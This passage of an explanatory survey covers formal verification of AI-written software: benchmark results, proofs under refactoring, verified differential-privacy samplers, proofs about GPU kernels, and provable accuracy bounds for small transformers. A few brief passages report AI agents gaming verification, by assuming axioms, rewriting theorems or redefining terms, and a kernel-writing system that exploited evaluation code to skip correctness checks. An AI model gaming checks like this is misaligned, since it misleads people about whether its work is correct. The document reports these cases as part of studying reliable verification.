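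The coding tools Claude Code and Codex solved between 93 and 100 of the 100 VeriSoftBench theorems even without Lwin's framework. Those theorems come with surrounding definitions and lemmas that people had already written. *SeVerus* (2026) gave agents less of this help in Rust projects and found that all three models succeeded less often and cost more.

In Vero, the best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. A repository has 63 specifications on average. If the failures were spread at random, the agent would complete about one repository of that size in 5,000. The failures must therefore be concentrated in the harder projects.

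In those projects, groups of specifications depend on the same few invariants, which the agent never found. Across the other runs that Ye and colleagues compared, agents proved 84 per cent of the specifications that needed no helper lemma, but only 51 per cent of those that depended on a chain of four or more lemmas. Specifications that involved several modules were only slightly harder to prove. Repeated calls to the same routine added more difficulty, probably because they need an invariant, as a loop does.

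These scores also depend on strict grading. Yao and colleagues often saw coding agents cheat as Spiwack's did, by assuming axioms or rewriting theorems. Lwin guards against a subtler trick, changing a definition that the theorem uses. If an agent redefines "greatest" to mean only "a member of the set", the theorem looks the same but no longer requires the largest value.

### Proofs after refactoring

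Programmers often refactor code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, made 458 such changes to VERINA programs and proved in Lean that each new version gives the same results as the old one. They then checked whether the original correctness proofs still worked without edits.

One of their changes moves a function's body into a helper. The program

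```
lastDigit(n) = n mod 10
```

becomes

```
helper(n)    = n mod 10
lastDigit(n) = helper(n)
```

The proof supplied with VERINA replaces lastDigit with its definition and then simplifies. After the change, this produces helper(n) instead of n mod 10, and the proof fails. Only 2 per cent of VERINA's human-written proofs still worked after this kind of change, compared with 10 to 25 per cent of proofs by three specialised models. Across all changes to the same tasks, the share of proofs that still worked was 16 to 20 percentage points higher for the models than for the human-written proofs.

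Most of the breakages were minor. Adding the helper's name to one line repaired 109 of the 139 failures that Mandiga and Li tried to fix this way. Their comparison of people and models covers at most 25 short functions, and the models were small and could prove no more than about a sixth of VERINA. It is weak evidence about the best current models, which can also write a new proof with little effort. A broken proof still takes some effort to deal with, because a developer can't tell from the failure alone whether the new code is wrong.

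Refactoring a routine doesn't affect callers whose proofs use only its triple, but a proof that depends on the routine's code can break, as lastDigit's did. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes agents that replace a function with a faster one and prove that the two always return the same result. As with lean-zip's fast loops, theorems about the old function's results then also hold for the new one. The agents managed this for 156 of VERINA's 189 functions.

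### Whether proved parts make a proved whole

De Moura claims that proved components remain correct when combined. This is true of the properties in their specifications, provided that each caller meets the preconditions and each component has a complete proof. A missing proof can go unnoticed, because some repositories contain lemmas without finished proofs, and any theorem that uses such a lemma is itself not fully proved. Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 VeriSoftBench tasks under the benchmark's rules, but only 89 of its solutions avoided non-standard axioms, a figure that rose to 96 with Lwin's framework.

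The specifications also have to be compatible. One might require a routine to return a list in ascending order, while another requires it to keep the original order. Either is easy to satisfy, but no routine can satisfy both for every list. Vero lets agents submit a formal proof of such a contradiction, and these proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

Properties outside the specifications, such as running time, don't carry over at all. The obvious recursive program for Fibonacci numbers adds the two previous ones, computing each from scratch. It is correct, but it makes about 40 billion calls to find the fiftieth number. A program that calls it could have a complete proof and still be too slow to use. Li and colleagues added instructions about efficiency to their tests because agents sometimes met the specification with exponential-time programs. Ye and colleagues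 identified five cases in Vero where agents replaced hard-to-verify algorithms with simpler, less efficient ones. The agents proved all 250 specifications for the replacements, but only 201 of the 250 had proofs for the original algorithms.

The remedy is to include running time in the specification. If A, f and B take at most T_A, T_f and T_B steps, running them in sequence takes at most T_A + T_f + T_B steps, and a hundred calls to f in a loop take at most 100·T_f. The framework behind CertiCoq's proofs can carry bounds of this kind from one compiler pass to the next.

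Memory use needs a different calculation. Suppose two routines each need 600 KB of working memory and the program has 1,000 KB. They fit if one finishes before the other starts, but if the first calls the second while still using its 600 KB, the program runs out of memory. A specification that gives only the result doesn't show which case applies.

Concurrency undermines the triple itself, because {P} f {Q} normally assumes that nothing else changes f's memory while it runs. Consider a routine that adds 10 to an account:

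```
deposit():
    x = balance
    balance = x + 10
```

When deposit() runs alone, it satisfies {balance = b} deposit() {balance = b + 10}. If two threads run it at the same time on a balance of 100, both may read 100 and write 110, so one deposit is lost. Extensions of separation logic prevent this by requiring threads to use separate memory or to take a lock before they access shared memory. Vero contains almost no concurrent protocols, so its scores don't measure how well agents handle proofs about concurrent code.

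Locks can in turn prevent progress. Suppose one routine takes lock A and then lock B, while another takes B and then A. Each finishes when it runs alone, but if they run together and each takes its first lock, both wait forever. Their partial-correctness triples still hold, because a postcondition applies only if the routine finishes. A standard solution is to number the locks and require every routine to take them in ascending order. This rule must be part of every routine's specification, since a single routine that ignores it can block the others.

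## Random samplers and numerical kernels: bounds on probability and rounding error

Most of the specifications so far demand exact results, but those of random samplers and numerical routines state approximate properties. For a sampler, the bound limits the probability of an event. For a numerical routine, it limits the distance between the computed result and the true one, since a 32-bit number has only about four billion possible values and even 1/3 has to be rounded. (A similar bound can require a trained network to be right on some minimum share of inputs.)

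### SampCert's random noise

AWS Clean Rooms is an Amazon service that lets companies compute statistics from each other's data without seeing individual records. It can add random noise to the results to protect the people in the data. According to June 2026 slides from Lean, the noise comes from SampCert, a Lean library with more than 12,000 lines of proof. People wrote both the samplers and the proofs, which *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) describes.

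Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Let M be a program that publishes a randomised result, and let t and t′ be two databases, one of which has one person's record more than the other. M is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible results:

```
Pr[M(t) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(t′) ∈ S]
```

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain mutation. If the count rises from 100 to 101 on the day Ana registers, anyone who knows when she registered can infer that she has the mutation. The hospital can prevent this by adding noise from the discrete Laplace distribution. For a whole number z and a scale s:

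```
Pr[noise = z] = (e^(1/s) − 1) / (e^(1/s) + 1) · e^(−|z|/s)
```

If e^(1/s) = 2, the noise is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, and +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and the probability keeps halving with each further step. The hospital then publishes "100" with probability 1/3 if the true count is 100, and with probability 1/6 if it is 101. Every published number is one step closer to one of these counts than to the other, so Ana's record changes its probability by a factor of exactly 2. This gives ε = ln 2, or about 0.69. In general, if one record can change the true result by at most Δ, a scale of s = Δ/ε gives ε-differential privacy.

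The argument fails if the noise doesn't have exactly this distribution. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that rounding in common floating-point samplers made some published values possible with one true result and impossible with the other. Anyone who saw such a value could tell the two databases apart with certainty, so no ε satisfied the definition. SampCert's samplers avoid this problem because they use only whole numbers and exact fractions.

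A fair coin is enough to generate the hospital's noise. The sampler tosses it until it lands tails, counts the heads, then tosses once more to choose a sign. If the result is −0, the sampler starts again, because otherwise zero could occur in two ways. Without the restart, +0 and −0 would each have probability 1/4, and +1 and −1 would each have 1/8. Discarding −0 leaves a total of 3/4, so 0 has probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3 and +1 has (1/8)/(3/4) = 1/6, as required.

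Other scales need a coin that shows heads with probability e^(−g) for some fraction g, which is an irrational number unless g is zero. SampCert uses a method that Clément Canonne and others published in 2020. For g between 0 and 1, the program attempts an event of probability g, then one of probability g/2, then g/3, and so on until an attempt fails. The first m attempts all succeed with probability g^m/m!. The program reports heads if the first failure comes on an odd-numbered attempt, which has probability:

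```
1 − g + g²/2! − g³/3! + ... = e^(−g)
```

The program thus produces an irrational probability exactly, using only events with rational probabilities.

These loops have no fixed limit on the number of passes, and an ordinary loop invariant would have to describe the probability of every state after each pass. De Medeiros and colleagues instead consider the loop cut off after k passes. They prove that the probability of each possible output reaches the right value at some k and stays there for every larger k. For example, a sampler that counts heads before the first tail needs three tosses to return 2, so that output has probability 0 for k below 3 and 1/8 from then on. They then prove that the output probabilities add up to 1, so the sampler finishes with probability 1, even though it could in principle toss heads forever.

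The two resulting theorems are that the sampler's outputs follow the discrete Laplace formula exactly, and that adding this noise to a result with the given Δ satisfies the privacy bound. De Medeiros and colleagues proved similar theorems for noise that follows a bell curve, using a definition of privacy that limits average rather than worst-case leakage. They also proved that two Laplace samplers have the same distribution, so the program can use whichever is faster for a given scale without a new privacy proof.

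Lean's compiler can't compile the samplers directly, because their definitions use real-number probabilities. For Amazon's deployment, a custom code extractor translates them into Dafny, another verification language, and Dafny's compiler produces Python. Both translations are part of the trusted base. An alternative needs only Lean's compiler and 57 lines of trusted C++, but Python was easier to deploy. The developers ran statistical tests on the output of both versions, which would reveal a large translation error but might miss a small bias. The theorems also assume that the operating system supplies perfectly random bytes.

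The proof doesn't cover timing either. In the coin example, large noise takes more tosses than small noise, so someone who can time the sampler learns something about the noise and can partly remove it.

When de Medeiros and colleagues wrote their paper, Amazon had deployed only the library's samplers, not its proved queries such as the private histogram. The proof therefore covers only a subroutine in that deployment, and the privacy guarantee depends on the caller supplying the right Δ. If one patient can appear in three rows of the hospital's table and the caller sets Δ to 1, the count can change by 3 and the real privacy parameter is 3ε.

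### Tests that AI-written GPU kernels passed

A GPU kernel is a routine that runs on a graphics processor in thousands of threads at once. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) Training and running AI models consist largely of executing these routines, so a faster one can save a lot of money, and companies now have language models write them. The usual check is to run the new kernel on a few random inputs and compare the results with those of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The comparison has to allow a tolerance, because two correct programs can round differently.

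In February 2025 Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer", named after NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs, and reported that it had produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that some of these kernels turned out to be bogus after a Twitter user examined them. Sakana then admitted, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and had sometimes avoided the correctness check.

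A kernel can also pass a fair test and still be wrong. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports an audit of machine-generated kernels that had passed the source system's own tests. The audit found that 39.5 per cent of them had faults that no choice of error tolerance would make acceptable. A single test can miss typical faults such as giving a different answer on each run or failing on inputs of another size.

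Stricter evaluation also shrinks the reported gains. *KernelBench* (2025) is a widely used set of PyTorch programs for which models must write faster kernels. When *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tightened the correctness checks and let PyTorch use a faster arithmetic mode, the average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times.

### How far a dot product can be off

A proved bound can replace a tolerance chosen by habit. The standard example is the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pairwise and adds the products. Matrix multiplication, the main computation in a neural network, consists of dot products.

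Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of significant bits. Each multiplication or addition returns the exact result times (1 + δ), where |δ| is at most u, provided that the result is neither too large nor too small for the format. The unit u is 2^−24 for 32-bit numbers and 2^−11 for the common 16-bit format. For three pairs, added from left to right, the computed result is:

```
((x1·y1·(1+δ1) + x2·y2·(1+δ2))·(1+δ4) + x3·y3·(1+δ3))·(1+δ5)
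```

The first product ends up with three rounding factors, from δ1, δ4 and δ5. With n pairs, no product collects more than n. The product of n such factors differs from 1 by at most γ = nu/(1 − nu), as long as nu is below 1, so:

```
|computed − exact| ≤ γ · Σ|x_i||y_i|,   where γ = nu/(1 − nu)
```

For n = 4096 in 32-bit arithmetic, nu is 2^12 · 2^−24, or about 0.00024, and γ is almost the same. If the routine adds up the products in 16-bit arithmetic, nu is 2 and the bound no longer applies. Even a bound of 2·Σ|x_i||y_i| would be useless, since a program that always returned zero would be off by at most Σ|x_i||y_i|.

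The 16-bit routine can be badly wrong. If all 8,192 inputs are 1, the correct answer is 4096. The 16-bit format can represent every whole number up to 2048 but not 2049, which rounds back to 2048, so the sum stops at 2048, half the correct value. A random test could easily miss this error. If the products are random numbers of both signs with a typical size of 1, the sum typically has a magnitude of around 64 and the routine is usually off by less than 1.

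Rounding errors often cancel, so the worst-case bound is usually pessimistic. Nicholas Higham and Theo Mary derived a smaller bound in 2019 by treating the δs as independent random variables with an average of zero. Their sum then behaves like a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with √n instead of n. For small errors the bound is roughly:

```
|computed − exact| ≤ λ·√n·u · Σ|x_i||y_i|
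```

It fails with probability at most about 2n·e^(−λ²/2), where the user chooses λ. For n = 4096 and λ = 6, that is about 1 in 8,000.

The assumption is doubtful, because rounding is deterministic. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (Ipsen and Zhou, 2019) derives related bounds, including one that doesn't require independent rounding errors, but acknowledges the objection that such errors apparently don't behave like random variables. The list of ones is a counterexample, because once the sum reaches 2048, every addition rounds down by 1 and the errors accumulate instead of cancelling. The probabilistic bound for 16-bit arithmetic allows an error of about 21 per cent of Σ|x_i||y_i|, but the actual error is 50 per cent. A proof assistant can check the derivation of such a bound, but the theorem applies to a program only if the assumption about its rounding errors is true.

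Changing the order of the additions is more reliable. A program can add the products in pairs, then add the pairs of sums, and so on. With 4096 products this takes 12 rounds of addition, so each product collects at most 13 rounding factors instead of up to 4096. The table gives the factor in front of Σ|x_i||y_i| in each case:

| Method, n = 4096 | 32-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| One after another, worst case | 0.00024 | no bound |
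| One after another, probabilistic (λ = 6) | 0.000023 | 0.21 |
| In pairs, worst case | 0.0000008 | 0.0064 |

Adding in pairs also suits a GPU, because different threads can compute the partial sums at the same time. Pairwise addition of the list of ones gives exactly 4096, even in 16-bit arithmetic.

### Testing whether two formulas are equal

A rounding bound limits the error in evaluating a formula, but someone who optimises a kernel also needs to know that the new version still computes the right formula. If a faster dot product accidentally leaves out the last of 4096 products, the missing term on random inputs is about 1 and the answer about 64, so the mistake can look like a rounding error.

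One solution is to run both programs on whole numbers modulo a prime p, where arithmetic is exact. These numbers form a finite field, meaning that a program can add, subtract, multiply and divide them (except by zero) without leaving the set. A formula built from additions and multiplications is a polynomial, and two such formulas are equal exactly when their difference D is the zero polynomial. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma states that if D is not zero and has degree at most d, and a tester picks each input independently and uniformly from a set S of field elements, then:

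```
Pr[D = 0 at the chosen point] ≤ d / |S|
```

With one variable, this holds because a non-zero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. With several, D can be written as a polynomial in the first variable, where j is the highest power of that variable. Its coefficient is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d − j in the other variables, so by induction their random values make it zero with probability at most (d − j)/|S|. If they don't, a polynomial of degree j in the first variable remains, and the random value of that variable is one of its roots with probability at most j/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|.

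In the example, D is the missing product x·y, which has degree 2. With p = 2^31 − 1 and inputs from the whole field, one random test misses the mistake with probability below one in a billion. Freivalds' method for checking a matrix product uses the same idea.

*Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in an optimiser that searches systematically, without a language model, for faster GPU programs equivalent to a given one. On six common neural-network components, the programs it found ran 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as those of existing systems.

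Neural networks also use division and exponentials, which the lemma doesn't cover. Mirage therefore works with two primes, p and q, where q divides p − 1. It computes modulo q inside an exponent and modulo p everywhere else, and it replaces e^x with ω^x, where ω is a random number whose q-th power is 1 modulo p. For example, with p = 7 and q = 3, ω can be 2, because 2³ = 8 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7. The law ω^a · ω^b = ω^(a+b) holds, as it does for e. The method allows only one exponential on any path from input to output, because an exponential's result is a number modulo p, which can't be used as an exponent modulo q.

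The guarantee for such programs is weaker. If the difference between two programs has k exponential terms, Wu and colleagues prove that an incorrect program passes one test with probability at most roughly 1 − 1/k. For k = 10, this bound is about 90 per cent, so reducing it to one in a million takes about 130 tests.

Wu and colleagues' implementation of Mirage runs a single test, using the small values p = 227 and q = 113 to keep the search fast. Their theorem requires k⁴ times the degree to be less than q, which is impossible here when k is 4 or more. They report no wrong acceptances in practice, and comparing every element of the output should catch many mistakes. But the strong guarantee requires an additional check on the best program found, which they had planned but not yet built.

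Small primes also cause a problem that repeating the tests can't solve. A program that returned 25,652·x instead of x would pass every test, because 25,652 leaves remainder 1 when divided by either 227 or 113. Mirage's search is unlikely to produce such a program, but a check on kernels written by a language model would need larger primes or several different ones. None of these tests measures rounding error, so a kernel that adds up its products in 16-bit arithmetic would also pass.

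### Proofs about AI-written kernels

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) describes Volta, a tool that compares kernels without relying on chance. Volta executes each kernel with symbols in place of numbers, obtains a formula for each element of the output, and converts the formulas to a standard form before comparing them. The programme of SPLASH (2026), a programming conference, describes its use on kernels optimised by people, compilers and language models. Volta works on PTX, the low-level code that NVIDIA's compilers produce, so its results don't depend on the translation from CUDA to PTX being correct. The size of the data must be fixed in advance, so each result covers one size.

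*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to do the proving. It first shows that a kernel is safe, meaning that it never accesses memory it shouldn't and has no data races. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location at the same time and at least one of them writes to it, as in the lost bank deposit. A language-model agent annotates the kernel for VerCors, an automatic verifier based on separation logic with permissions. The permissions for each location add up to at most 1. A thread needs a permission of 1 to write to a location and any positive fraction to read it, so no thread can read a location while another may write to it.

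The agent tried this on 100 KernelBench kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 had written, and 74 passed. VerCors failed spuriously on 17. One correct kernel, for instance, passed only after a person limited the facts that the verifier considered at one step. On the other nine, the agent couldn't find the right permissions. Verification averaged about three minutes per kernel. The agent relied heavily on a guide it had compiled from earlier successes. Without the guide and examples, it couldn't verify any kernels.

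ProofWright proved only 14 of the 100 kernels equivalent to their PyTorch originals, all simple ones in which each thread computes one output. The proofs treat numbers as integers or reals. In one, the agent used Rocq to prove that ReLU, which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, equals (x + |x|)/2. This is true of integers, but in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic the largest finite number is 65,504. For x = 40,000, the sum x + |x| overflows, and the formula returns infinity instead of 40,000.

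The same example shows how an error can enter between the two tools. After the Rocq proof, a language model translates the formula into an annotation, and VerCors checks the kernel against that annotation. As printed in the paper, both the annotation and the kernel compute x + |x|/2 instead of (x + |x|)/2, so for x = 2 they give 3 instead of 2. VerCors could accept this kernel because it matches its annotation. The missing brackets may be a misprint, but neither tool would catch such a mistake. Chatterjee and colleagues checked the translations by hand and plan to replace the language model with an ordinary program.

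Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, close both gaps. Ordinary programs translate the PyTorch original and the CUDA kernel into Lean, and the theorem requires them to give identical 32-bit floating-point results, down to the last bit. A model writes the kernel and tries to complete the proof, with up to five attempts, while VerCors checks safety separately. The results for 30 KernelBench problems were:

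| Proved within five attempts | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the PyTorch specification | 30 | 18 |
| Safe | 23 | 23 |
| Both in the same attempt | 22 | 11 |

The proofs revealed differences that tests rarely detect. Floating-point arithmetic has a negative zero, which compares as equal to positive zero but is a distinct value. One of Claude's kernels returned negative zero where the specification required positive zero, and Claude corrected the code. A more serious case involved NaN ("not a number"), the value that marks an invalid calculation. GPT-5.6 Terra repeatedly used a maximum function that ignores NaN, although the specification requires NaN to be passed on. Such a kernel can hide an invalid calculation when a row contains a NaN, and all five attempts correctly failed to verify in Lean.

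Lean has no exact description of how a GPU computes exponentials, so Browne and colleagues treat the exponential as an unknown function. The theorem then holds for any such function, provided that PyTorch and the kernel use the same one. That assumption is reasonable if both run on the same device and call the same library, but it may fail if PyTorch runs on a CPU. The result also depends on VerCors, on an automatic solver, and on the program that turns the parallel kernel into a sequential one for Lean.

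Requiring a kernel to give exactly the same results as its specification is demanding, and sometimes the wrong choice. The kernel must add numbers in the same order as the specification, so one that adds in pairs would fail even though its worst-case error is far smaller. Browne and colleagues say that they weren't trying to produce fast kernels. For someone who is, the requirement rules out reordering the additions, which is one of the most useful changes.

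*LARK* (2026) takes the opposite approach and proves equivalence under exact arithmetic, so a kernel may add numbers in any order. For each programming language, people define once in Lean how a GPU works and what each operation does. An agent then splits a kernel into segments and proves them one at a time, and Lean also checks that the segments together make up the whole kernel. With Claude Opus 5.5, LARK verified all five of the more complex benchmark kernels in its tests.

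LARK verified nine of ten kernels drawn at random from popular open-source software for running language models, and found a previously unknown data race in the tenth. Ten is a small sample, but finding a real bug in kernels that people use is better evidence of practical value than another benchmark score.

None of these four systems proves a rounding bound, although such a bound would fit well with LARK's kind of theorem. If a kernel and its reference compute the same formula in exact arithmetic, their floating-point results can differ by at most the sum of their rounding errors. For a 4096-term dot product in 32-bit arithmetic, if the reference adds terms one after another and the kernel adds them in pairs, the results can differ by at most about 0.00024·Σ|x_i||y_i|. Almost all of this bound comes from the reference's rounding error. A tester could use the bound as the tolerance when comparing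 the two results.

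## A proved lower bound on a trained network's accuracy

A proof about a GPU kernel can show that the hardware carries out a neural network's arithmetic correctly, but not that the network's answers are right. An automatic training procedure, rather than a programmer, determined the network's behaviour by adjusting numbers called weights until the network did well on examples. Most networks have no exact specification. For example, nobody can define in logic what makes a photograph a picture of a cat. Where an exact specification exists, a trained network usually violates it on some inputs. The natural claim to prove is therefore an approximate property, such as "the network is right on at least 95 per cent of inputs".

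*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds of this kind for small transformers, the type of network behind language models. People devised the proofs, in a project led by Jason Gross, one of the verification experts behind Anthropic's work on the 123 libraries.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

The networks receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64^4, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds, each with about 8,300 weights. They trained each network on 384,000 random inputs, less than 2.5 per cent of the total. On average, the networks are right on 99.92 per cent of all inputs.

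If every input x is equally likely, the theorem about a network N is:

```
Pr[N(x) = largest number in x] ≥ b
```

Its proof combines a program C, which calculates b from the network's weights, with a mathematical argument that C never returns more than the true accuracy for any network of this design. Running C on one network's weights completes the proof for that network. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

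The argument is ordinary mathematics and C ran in PyTorch, so no proof assistant checked either. The argument also assumes exact real numbers, and rounding errors were left to later work.

The simplest version of C runs the network on every input and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, it would take 2^148 operations, about 2^70 times as many as OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3.

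Testing a random sample is enough to estimate a network's average accuracy. With 100,000 random inputs, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by more than one percentage point is below one in a hundred million. A proof can provide more information, because it bounds the accuracy separately on different groups of inputs. Those bounds can be recombined for any other mix of inputs, including one an attacker chooses.

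### How understanding the network shortens the proof

Gross and colleagues shortened the proof with mechanistic interpretability, working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. These networks have a single attention head, a component that divides its attention among the four numbers. A number's score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number, and its share of attention is proportional to e^score, so 40 gets about 3.4 times as much as 39. Each number then contributes to the network's choice of output, mostly in favor of itself, in proportion to its share.

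Given 40, 38, 10 and 5, the network pays 92 per cent of its attention to 40, which wins easily. Given 40, 39, 39 and 39, it pays only 53 per cent to 40, and small irregularities elsewhere in the network can tip the result. (The numbers 0 to 6 often fail to vote for themselves, but this matters only when all four are that small, in about one input in 7,000.)

This structure makes most of the 16.8 million checks unnecessary. Call the largest number m, the last one q and the other two a and b. The last number has a special role because the network calculates its attention from that position. With m and q fixed, and ignoring the small effect of order, each number adds a fixed amount to the right answer's lead over any given wrong answer. Up to a positive factor, which can't change the winner, the lead is a sum of four contributions s:

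```
lead(m, a, b, q) = s(m) + s(a) + s(b) + s(q)
                 = ½·lead(m, a, a, q) + ½·lead(m, b, b, q)
```

If the network is right on (m, a, a, q) and on (m, b, b, q), both leads on the second line are positive, so it is also right on (m, a, b, q). C therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of m, q and a third number, and C assumes the worst order for each. It reuses intermediate results, so it needs only about 2^25 (34 million) operations, four million times fewer than checking every input would take.

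The proved accuracy falls to 95.31 per cent on average. For example, if a network is wrong on (40, 39, 39, 39), the proof also has to count (40, 39, 5, 39) as wrong, even though the network may get it right.

Gross and colleagues used the same method for longer inputs. They proved average lower bounds on accuracy of 94.1 per cent for networks that find the largest of five numbers, 91.4 per cent for ten and 88.4 per cent for twenty, each in under two minutes.

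### Shorter proofs, looser bounds

To shorten the proof further, C has to avoid going through combinations of three numbers. Attention depends on a number's size and very little on q, so C can treat all third numbers well below m as one group and assume the worst case in it. C also finds the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which makes the bound looser because those worst cases may never occur together.

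Suppose two parts of a sum both depend on y. They are 0 and 10 when y = 1, and 10 and 0 when y = 2. The sum is always 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives a lower bound of 0. If the second part depends on almost nothing except y, C can move the second part's average for each y into the first part. The first part is then 10 in both cases, and the bound rises to 10. The researchers can tell where this averaging step will help if they know which parts of the network barely vary.

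Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: checking every input, the proof with three numbers, and 100 variants that consider only two numbers at a time. Typical results for four-number inputs were:

| Strategy | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Two at a time, with the averaging step | 2^21 | 70.2% |
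| Two at a time, without it | 2^21 | 34.9% |

Going from three numbers to two cuts the work by a factor of 16 but lowers the bound by 25 percentage points, which isn't worthwhile for networks this small. The reduction in work grows with the range of numbers. For ten numbers between 0 and 127, the work falls by a factor of about 128, and the bound drops from 88.2 to 62.2 per cent.

Gross and colleagues suggest using such bounds to grade explanations of how networks work, since a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. Their evidence comes from proofs that treat attention as following one simple pattern. Bounds tended to be tighter for networks that followed the pattern more closely, but even for the proof strategy with the clearest trend, this accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation in tightness.

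### Why small errors ruin a worst-case bound

An explanation of a network always leaves something out. What it leaves out looks like noise, and a proof has to assume that this noise lowers the network's accuracy as much as possible.

Suppose the unexplained part of each layer is a 100 × 100 matrix whose entries are all 0.1 or −0.1. When two such matrices are multiplied, each entry of the result is a sum of 100 terms, each 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel and a typical entry is again about 0.1 in size. In the worst case, all the terms have the same sign and the entry has size 1. Each further multiplication leaves the typical size unchanged but multiplies the worst case by 10. After six multiplications, the worst-case bound is 100,000, while a typical entry is still about 0.1 in size.

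Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with one layer, because the attention scores come from a product of several matrices. When they simplified each matrix separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy they could prove was close to zero. Multiplying the matrices out shows that the errors cancel, but a shorter proof is meant to avoid that multiplication. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise cancels.

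Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal verification for AI security, considers the project close to a negative result. Dougherty argues that the proofs require too many resources even for a toy problem, so proofs about the large transformers people use would be infeasible. Dougherty would rather verify the ordinary software around AI systems.

Dougherty describes the computation needed as just under cubic in the width of the network, but for the 95 per cent bound it is actually cubic in the number of different input symbols and quadratic in the input's length. For GPT-3's 50,257 symbols and 2,048 positions, that would be very roughly 10^21 operations, a small fraction of the 3 × 10^23 that training took. The greater obstacle to proving such a bound for GPT-3 is that the argument about leads applies only to a network with a single attention layer and no other processing layers. GPT-3 has 96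 layers, and worst-case errors could grow at each one.

Gross and colleagues leave open whether their approach can scale. They argue that the difficulties in the proofs reflect gaps in people's understanding of networks, so the proofs are useful for measuring that understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) later took up this more modest use, recommending compact proofs for judging explanations that researchers obtain by other methods. It cites two follow-up papers.

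### Assuming independence until shown otherwise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the project, drew a different conclusion. In its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, Jacob Hilton argues that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks because proving that something has no structure is so hard. For example, almost every mathematician believes that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, but nobody has proved it.

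The Alignment Research Center's alternative is a heuristic argument, which assumes that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection. The center's *Research update* gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. The estimate starts at 90, which is 20 times the average digit, 4.5. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the digit for √102 is 4, which lowers it back to 90. The true sum is 78. The estimate was a reasonable guess, whereas the only bounds available without calculating any digits are 0 and 180.

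Pointing out structure can change an estimate much more. Hilton describes a circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs that ends in an OR gate, which outputs TRUE if either of its two inputs is TRUE. One half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other, so the output is always TRUE. Without knowing this, one might assume that the gate's two inputs are independent and each TRUE half the time, and estimate that the circuit outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. Pointing out the structure raises the estimate to 100 per cent, and in this case the explanation is also a proof.

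ARC scores such explanations in bits, adding the number needed to state the explanation to the number needed for whatever it leaves unexplained. With no explanation, 256 TRUE outputs in a row take 256 bits, as many as 256 coin tosses that all land heads. Noticing the OR gate takes 1 bit and reduces the unexplained part to about 106 bits. Describing the whole pattern takes 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. The score combines an explanation's length and accuracy in one number, while Gross and colleagues have to trade length off against accuracy.

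ARC also made a heuristic estimate of the accuracy of the networks that find the largest number. The method roughly followed the proof with three numbers at a time, but estimated the errors instead of assuming the worst case. The estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

The drawback is that a heuristic estimate may be too high or too low, and new information can overturn it. This matters most for rare disasters. In Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, Eric Neyman imagines a catastrophe that requires three seemingly independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying gives 10^−18, which is too small to check by random testing. But if the three events always happen together, the true probability is 10^−6, a trillion times higher. A proof would have to establish that the events are independent, whereas a heuristic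 argument can assume they are as long as nobody has found a connection.

Someone could also hide a connection deliberately. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to record structure in networks as it forms during training.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

A heuristic argument is reliable only if every surprising pattern has an explanation that someone could point out. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has a similar idea, the no-coincidence principle, which says that any apparent outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11 per cent of π's digits were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits.

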